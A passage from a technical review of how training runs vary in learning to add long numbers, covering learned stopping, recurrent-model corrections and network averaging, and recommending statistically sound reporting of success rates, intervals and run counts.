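| Distinct symbols | 20 | 66.1% | 34.0 | 24.4% | 20 |
| Distinct symbols | n | 78.5% | 17.5 | 64.5% | 35 |
| Distinct symbols | n ± 5 | 73.2% | 9.3 | 68.8% | 40 |
| Distinct symbols | Learned | 82.8% | 3.3 | 77.5% | 40 |
| Copying | 20 | 62.3% | 27.7 | 33.0% | 25 |
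| Copying | n | 68.7% | 13.2 | 43.8% | 35 |
| Copying | n ± 5 | 55.9% | 8.5 | 54.4% | 30 |
| Copying | Learned | 43.2% | 2.7 | 41.3% | 25 |

On addition, learned stopping raised accuracy and narrowed the spread between runs, but it may not have improved the best runs much. If accuracies are roughly normal, the best of 32 runs should score about 50% with a fixed 20 passes and about 51% with learned stopping. The gain would then come mainly from more runs scoring close to the best. Even with learned stopping, mean accuracy stays above 90% only up to 30 digits, about 1.6 times the length of the longest training sums.

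Copying is the clearest case of a training change that made results consistent but poor. Compared with one pass per symbol, learned stopping cut the standard deviation of best-pass accuracy from 13.2 to 2.7 points, but it also lowered the mean from 68.7% to 43.2%. Even a run two standard deviations above the mean would score only about 49%. The gap was much smaller when models used their own stopping rules (41.3% for learned stopping and 43.8% for one pass per symbol), because models trained with one pass per symbol often had the right answer at a pass other than the one where they stopped. Random passes had the highest accuracy under the models' own stopping rules.

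Learning when to stop doesn't stabilize training by itself. PonderNet, an earlier method, computes the loss after every pass and weights it by the probability of stopping there. On addition, a version of it averaged 29.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 15.1 points, the widest spread of any method tested on that task. It often settled on almost a single number of passes, perhaps because a pass with a slightly higher probability gets more training, which raises its probability further. RL-Halting also settled on nearly one number of passes when its entropy bonus was removed, and its accuracy fell to 12.5%. With a bonus 100 times the usual size, accuracy was 31.4%, so the method needs some tuning.

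All these models were small and trained from scratch. Kuo and colleagues leave open whether varying the number of passes would help pretrained models.

### Paired seeds in a recurrent model

The spread can also narrow because strong runs get worse while weak ones get better. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) shows this in its seed-by-seed results. The models take a sequence of digits from 0 to 4 and output the running total modulo 5 at every position. Training sequences had up to 40 digits, and those in the main test had 80.

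The model is recurrent, meaning that it carries a state from one position to later ones. Its state consists of angles, and at each position every layer proposes a change δ to them, based on the current position and the five before it. The modification adds attention over the proposals from up to 40 earlier positions, which produces a small correction:

corrected change = δ + 0.05 × tanh(attention over proposals)

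Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction never exceeds 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Goo and colleagues added it to the top layer of three and trained seven pairs of models. Both models in a pair received the same data and started with the same values for all the weights they had in common. Accuracy on the last position of 80-digit sequences was:

| Seed | Without correction | With correction |
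|---|---|---|
| 42 | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| 43 | 85.6% | 68.5% |
| 44 | 44.1% | 65.7% |
| 45 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| 46 | 33.1% | 62.2% |
| 47 | 86.6% | 80.1% |
| 48 | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Mean | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Standard deviation | 22.4 points | 8.3 points |

The two weakest seeds improved and the other five got worse. Whether the correction made success more common depends on the threshold. The number of runs above 60% rose from five to seven, but the number above 80% fell from four to one.

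Goo and colleagues chose the size of the correction after trying it on seeds 42 to 44, partly because the spread across those seeds was small at that size. That choice could exaggerate the benefit, but the four later seeds show a similar reduction in spread, from 25.2 to 9.9 points.

The benefit seems to arise during training. When the researchers switched the correction off in the trained models, the mean was still 70.6% and the standard deviation 8.6 points. When they kept the correction but blocked gradients from flowing through it to the proposals during training, the mean fell to 65.3% and the standard deviation was 12.4 points.

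A simpler change worked at least as well. Letting the top layer attend directly to the 40 previous positions gave a mean accuracy of 74.8% with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The same change in the bottom layer reduced accuracy to 19.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points over three seeds. Those runs were consistent but no better than guessing (20%), even though they scored about 98% at the longest training length.

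The reduction in spread also nearly disappeared on longer sequences. At 160 digits, the standard deviation was 16.3 points without the correction and 15.1 with it, and at 320 digits both kinds of model scored close to chance.

This is weak evidence about multi-digit arithmetic. Tracking a total modulo 5 resembles tracking a carry because the model only has to remember one of a few states. But in this task the model never has to match digits from two operands, and it receives the correct running total at every position during training. Goo and colleagues did not test addition or multiplication of long numbers.

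### Averaging many networks

Averaging instead leaves the runs as they are and cancels out their differences. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that, with high probability, an average of enough networks can add and multiply binary numbers exactly.

The proof applies to infinitely wide two-layer networks without attention. An existing theory, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training changes the random initial weights of such networks. Across seeds, each output of the trained network follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² can be calculated.

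The networks don't train on finished sums. For addition, the procedure is:

1. The training data consist of separate rules for each column, such as "if both bits are 1, write a carry". Each column needs three rules for its two bits and one for passing on a carry.
2. The researchers encode the rules as orthogonal vectors (vectors at right angles to one another), which limits interference between them.
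3. The trained network updates all columns at once. Rounding turns its outputs into bits, and the network then receives these bits as its next input.
4. After at most two steps per column, the input holds the finished sum.

Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 training examples, although there are more than a million such sums. Multiplication uses the same approach, with more rules and up to 430 steps for 10-bit numbers.

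Back de Luca and colleagues first prove that the mean μ is positive when the correct bit is 1 and zero or negative when it is 0. The proof requires that few other rules set the same output bit. Addition has at most one such conflict, and the proof allows more than one.

A single network can still get a bit wrong, because its output varies around μ. Averaging N independently trained networks reduces the variance to σ²/N. For one step on a given input, every bit is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if:

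N ≥ 8 × max(σ²/μ²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of training examples, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and the maximum is over the output bits. In a hypothetical case where σ is at most three times |μ|, k is 40 and δ is 1%, about 650 networks are enough. Guaranteeing every step of every sum of a given length takes a number of networks that grows with the square of the bit length, so doubling the length requires roughly four times as many.

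The guarantee doesn't cover length generalization, because longer numbers need a larger input and the networks have to be retrained. Back de Luca and colleagues checked the theoretical mean numerically for numbers of up to 10 bits. They trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits.

Averaging works here because the mean is provably correct and each network's errors scatter around it. This isn't guaranteed for transformers trained on finished sums, because most runs may share a fault, as the Neural GPUs did with long carries.

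## How length extrapolation results should be reported

Suppose 30% of a recipe's training runs learn to add long numbers. A team that trains ten runs and reports the best one has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of reporting a success. Another team that trains three runs has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of getting only failures. The two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same recipe, even if both report their results honestly.

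### What the best run hides

The chance that the best run succeeds depends on the number of runs as well as on the recipe:

| Success rate | One run | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten runs, the last three recipes look almost the same.

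Comparing best runs is also unfair if one method had more attempts. If two methods are equally good and scores never tie, the best of ten runs with one method beats a single run with the other 10 times out of 11. Zhou and colleagues compared their best of ten with another team's best of ten, but for three other methods they copied the values from the original papers. Their method may well be better than those three, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from extra attempts.

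Some plots show the best result across runs separately at each length. Kuo and colleagues draw such a line next to the curves of the individual runs. The best run at 30 digits may not be the best at 50, so there may be no single model that performs as well as the line at every length.

A best run that fails is more informative, since ten failures out of ten put the success rate below about 26%, with 95% confidence.

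### Why an average describes two clusters poorly

Suppose again that successful runs score 90% on long sums and failed runs 10%. At a success rate of 30%, the mean is 34% and the standard deviation is about 37 points. No run scores near 34%, and one standard deviation below the mean is a negative accuracy.

Very different results can have the same mean and standard deviation. If accuracy is spread evenly across runs between 0% and 100%, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 29 points, the same as when half the runs score 21% and half score 79%.

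Medians have a similar problem. The median run is a failure until about half the runs succeed, so a method with a 30% success rate still has a failed median run.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that, on a set of Atari games, a fuller statistical analysis led to substantially different conclusions from those based on single averages. For comparisons based on few runs, it recommends interval estimates, performance profiles and interquartile means, two of which suit arithmetic well.

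The interquartile mean is the exception, at least for a single task whose scores form two clusters. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If 6 of 20 runs score 90% and the others 10%, it discards five of the six successes and comes to 18%. With five or fewer successes, it is 10%, the same as if no run had succeeded.

A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. When runs form two clusters, the curve is flat between them, and the height of the flat part is the success rate. Readers can see from the curve whether a threshold of 20% or 90% would change the result.

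### Success rates with intervals

Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, proposed reporting success rates for a different kind of network, built with the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), a layer designed for exact arithmetic on real numbers. For these networks, extrapolation means handling larger values instead of more digits. In the standard task, the network receives 100 numbers between 1 and 2, adds up two overlapping subsets and applies an operation such as multiplication to the two sums. The test uses numbers between 2 and 6.

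Earlier work compared models by the mean squared error of a single run, but it is hard to tell from such an error whether a model has found the right solution. Madsen and Johansen therefore set a pass mark:

1. Take the weights of a perfect solution and shift each one by 0.00001.
2. Measure the mean squared error of this nearly perfect solution on a million examples from the test range.
3. Count a run as successful if its own error on the test range is lower.

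With 100 seeds per model, they found these success rates:

| Operation | Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Multiplication unit of the NALU | 31% | 23–41% |
| Multiplication | Full NALU | 0% | 0–4% |
| Addition | Plain linear network | 100% | 96–100% |
| Subtraction | Plain linear network | 7% | 3–14% |
| Subtraction | Full NALU | 14% | 9–22% |

Reporting only the best run would have made the linear network look equally good at addition and subtraction. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) later used the same method, also with a 95% interval. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) still found no standard way to measure arithmetic extrapolation. It recommends using enough seeds to reveal a lack of robustness while keeping the amount of computation reasonable, but it doesn't fix a number.

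The intervals are Wilson intervals. If a share p of n runs succeeds, the limits are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, so the recipe could fail about nine times in ten or succeed more than half the time. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For no successes in 10 runs, it gives 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval gives 0% to 28%. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs to estimate uncertainty, also gives a zero-width interval when every run has the same outcome.

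The n in these formulas is the number of runs. Ten runs tested on 1,000 sums each give 10,000 answers, but the answers from one run succeed or fail together. In the example with a mean of 34%, treating all 10,000 as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, while the standard error across runs is about 12 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs per method is:

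n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

| Success rates | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 30% and 90% | 10 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |

An exact test needs somewhat more runs, especially where the numbers are small. With ten runs per method, a study would detect the difference between 30% and 60% about a quarter of the time. With three runs each, the worse method would do at least as well as the better one in about 35% of studies.

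*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) suggests judging a new method by the probability that one of its runs beats a run of the old method. If each run either passes or fails, a method with a 60% success rate beats one with a 30% rate in 42% of pairs, loses in 12% and ties in 46%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a probability of 65%.

### Which sources of randomness to vary

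Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible. Repeating runs that share a fixed choice reduces only part of the error. Let σ² be the total variance of accuracy across runs and σ_d² the part due to data order. The variance of the mean over n runs is:

- with a new data order for each run, σ²/n;
- with one data order for all runs, σ_d² + (σ² − σ_d²)/n.

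If data order accounts for a quarter of the variance, ten runs on one order give only about as much information as three runs with separate orders. The ten FIRE runs in the 2024 addition study all shared one order, so their success rate may be specific to that order. This design was right for isolating the effect of the initial weights, but runs meant to estimate how often the recipe works should vary every source of randomness.

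To compare sources of variance, Bouthillier and colleagues trained 200 runs for each source on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

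These were not tests of length extrapolation, so the ranking may differ for addition. Researchers can generate as many arithmetic test problems as they like, so they can easily avoid errors from a small test set. They can draw a new training set for every run almost as easily.

### What current protocols can answer

A claim that a model can extrapolate needs only one genuine success. A claim that a training method works needs a success rate. Published protocols differ in which of these claims they can support:

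| Study | What it reports | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Best of ten runs, next to values copied from three other papers | That a solution exists |
| Delétang and colleagues | Best of ten runs | That a solution exists, or that success is probably rare |
| Kuo and colleagues, best-pass accuracy | Mean over runs, with the number of passes chosen using the correct answer | Whether the models reach the right answer at some pass |
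| Kuo and colleagues, own-rule accuracy | Mean over runs, with the method's own stopping rule | How well the whole method works on average |
| Yang and colleagues, on regular languages | Best of five runs that were perfect in-distribution | That a solution exists |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | Best of three runs with spaces, one run without | That a solution exists with spaces |
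| *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* | Share of runs above a threshold, and their mean | How reliable training is |
| Madsen and Johansen | Success rate over 50 or 100 runs, with an interval | How reliable training is |

Several of these studies also report results beyond their main figure. Zhou and colleagues plot all ten runs in an appendix, so readers can count how many succeed at any threshold.

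The gap between Kuo and colleagues' two measures can't be attributed entirely to stopping at the wrong pass, because the two averages may come from different sets of runs. The search for the best pass also ended at n + 2 passes, while the learned stopping rule could use up to 30, so on sums of 20 or 25 digits the rule could stop at a pass outside the search range.

Yang and colleagues first tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate for each language. Among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, they picked the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then trained up to 1,000 new initializations of that configuration, stopping once five had perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The main figure shows the best of the five, and an appendix gives their average.

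This selection makes the failures on languages outside C-RASP more convincing, since even the best configuration and run could not extrapolate. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably training succeeds on the other languages. Five suitable runs in five attempts would suggest far more reliable training than five in 500, so the number of attempts should be reported with the average.

In the study of fixed-length multiplication, all three runs with spaces did far better than the only run without them. But if spaces made no difference, the run without them would be the worst of the four a quarter of the time. The paper acknowledges that it has only one run without spaces. If four more runs without spaces also did worse than all three runs with them, the probability of such a split by chance would be 1 in 56.

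### Metrics, lengths and carry tests

Exact match should decide whether a run succeeds, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Per-digit accuracy shows how close the failures came, but it can be misleadingly high: if errors are independent, 99.9% per-digit accuracy gives only about 90% exact match on 101-digit answers.

Token accuracy can be misleading when the answer contains index hints, because half the tokens are then markers, which are easy to predict. If a model gets every marker right and 99% of the digits, its token accuracy is 99.5%, but its exact match on 101-digit answers is about 36%. Papers should report digit accuracy separately. They should also state whether the model was given the correct earlier digits or had to continue from its own output, since errors can build up only in the second case.

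An average over several lengths hides where a model fails. Kuo and colleagues, for example, average over nine lengths from 20 to 60 digits. On those lengths, a model that solves every sum up to 35 digits and none of the longer ones would average 44%, and so would a model that solves 44% of sums at every length. Plotting accuracy against length for each run distinguishes the two.

Kuo and colleagues also report the longest length at which mean accuracy is at least 90%. If half the runs are perfect up to 60 digits and the others fail just beyond the training range, this measure puts the limit for the whole set at the training range. Finding the limit separately for each run would show both groups. A run's limit would be the longest length up to which its accuracy never falls below 90%.

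Random sums contain almost no long carry chains, so carries need their own test. A useful pair is:

- 12345 + 87655 = 100000, where a carry from the units passes through four more columns;
- 12345 + 87654 = 99999, where the same four columns add to 9 but no carry arrives.

A model that has learned to carry whenever it finds several such columns in a row will get the second sum wrong. Test sets can extend both patterns to any length. If a model solves 300 randomly generated sums of one type without an error, its error rate on that type is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

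### Choosing a checkpoint without long sums

Accuracy on long sums can change a lot between checkpoints, so picking the checkpoint with the best long-sum score inflates the result further, beyond the effect of picking the best run. If checkpoint scores varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 would average about 69%. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller.

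Madsen and Johansen chose the checkpoint using validation data from the training range only. That works less well for addition models that already have perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, since their checkpoints all get the same validation score. The simplest solution is to fix the number of training steps in advance and test the final checkpoint. Researchers could also select on slightly longer sums, such as 41 to 50 digits after training on up to 40, but they should then claim extrapolation only beyond 50 digits.

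The same applies to hyperparameters. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs by comparing accuracy on 100-digit sums, the length of their main result. Those sums were longer than any in training, but they had already influenced the recipe. Training new runs with the settings frozen and testing them at a length not used for tuning would give a cleaner result.

### Whether repeated runs cost too much

Training a small model many times takes a modest amount of compute. According to Kuo and colleagues, a run of their looped transformer typically takes less than four hours on one graphics processor. Comparing two methods with 42 runs each would then take under 336 processor-hours, or two weeks on a single processor. A study with many ablations can't repeat every condition this many times, but it could use few runs to explore and many for the one or two comparisons that support its main claim.

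Part of the compute goes to tuning, because an ideal comparison would repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and then varying the other sources of randomness came closer to this ideal than varying fewer sources did, and used 1/51 of the compute the ideal would need.

The objection is much stronger for large pretrained models, because hardly anyone can pretrain one 42 times. Repeated training isn't necessary when the claim is about one released model. Users will run that particular model, so its performance on a large and varied set of problems is what matters. But for a claim about a training method, one successful run leaves a Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the method's success rate, and a large budget for that run doesn't narrow it.

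Researchers can repeat the parts of training that take less compute, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did by retraining Qwen2.5 models with randomized final layers. They can also fine-tune the same model with many seeds. Neither method captures the variation between pretraining runs, so researchers should report which stage they repeated.

### A minimum report

A paper on length extrapolation should include at least the following:

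1. The number format, the position encoding, and the lengths in training and testing.
2. The number of runs started, the reasons for excluding any, and which sources of randomness varied.
3. A success threshold and test length, both fixed before testing.
4. The number of successful runs, with a 95% interval.
5. The score of every run at several lengths.
6. Exact match and per-digit accuracy, on random sums and on sums with long carries.
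7. The data used to choose the checkpoint and the hyperparameters.
8. For comparisons, the number of runs and the amount of tuning for each method.

Here is a completed report for an invented addition experiment:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Reversed format, index hints, FIRE, randomized positions |
| Training and test lengths | 1–40 digits; 40, 60, 80 and 100 digits |
| Runs | 20 started, none excluded |
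| Randomness | New initial weights, training data and data order for each run |
| Success threshold | At least 90% exact match at 100 digits, on both random sums and long-carry sums |
| Test sets | 1,000 random sums per length; 1,000 long-carry sums of 100 digits, half of them with no carry arriving |
| Successful runs | 5 of 20, or 25% (95% interval 11–47%) |
| Runs above 90% on random sums, by length | 40 digits: 20; 60 digits: 14; 80 digits: 10; 100 digits: 7 |
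| Exact match of each run on random 100-digit sums (%) | 98, 97, 97, 96, 95, 94, 92, 61, 34, 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Long-carry sums | 5 of the 7 runs above 90% on random sums also passed this test |
| Per-digit accuracy on random 100-digit sums | At least 99.9% in the 7 best runs; median of 96% in the other 13 |
| Checkpoint | Final one, after 50,000 steps |
| Hyperparameters | Chosen on sums of up to 40 digits, using separate runs |
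| Comparison | None |

The abstract of such a paper could state that 5 of 20 runs extrapolated from 40 to 100 digits, including on sums with long carries, and that the best run solved 98% of random 100-digit sums.
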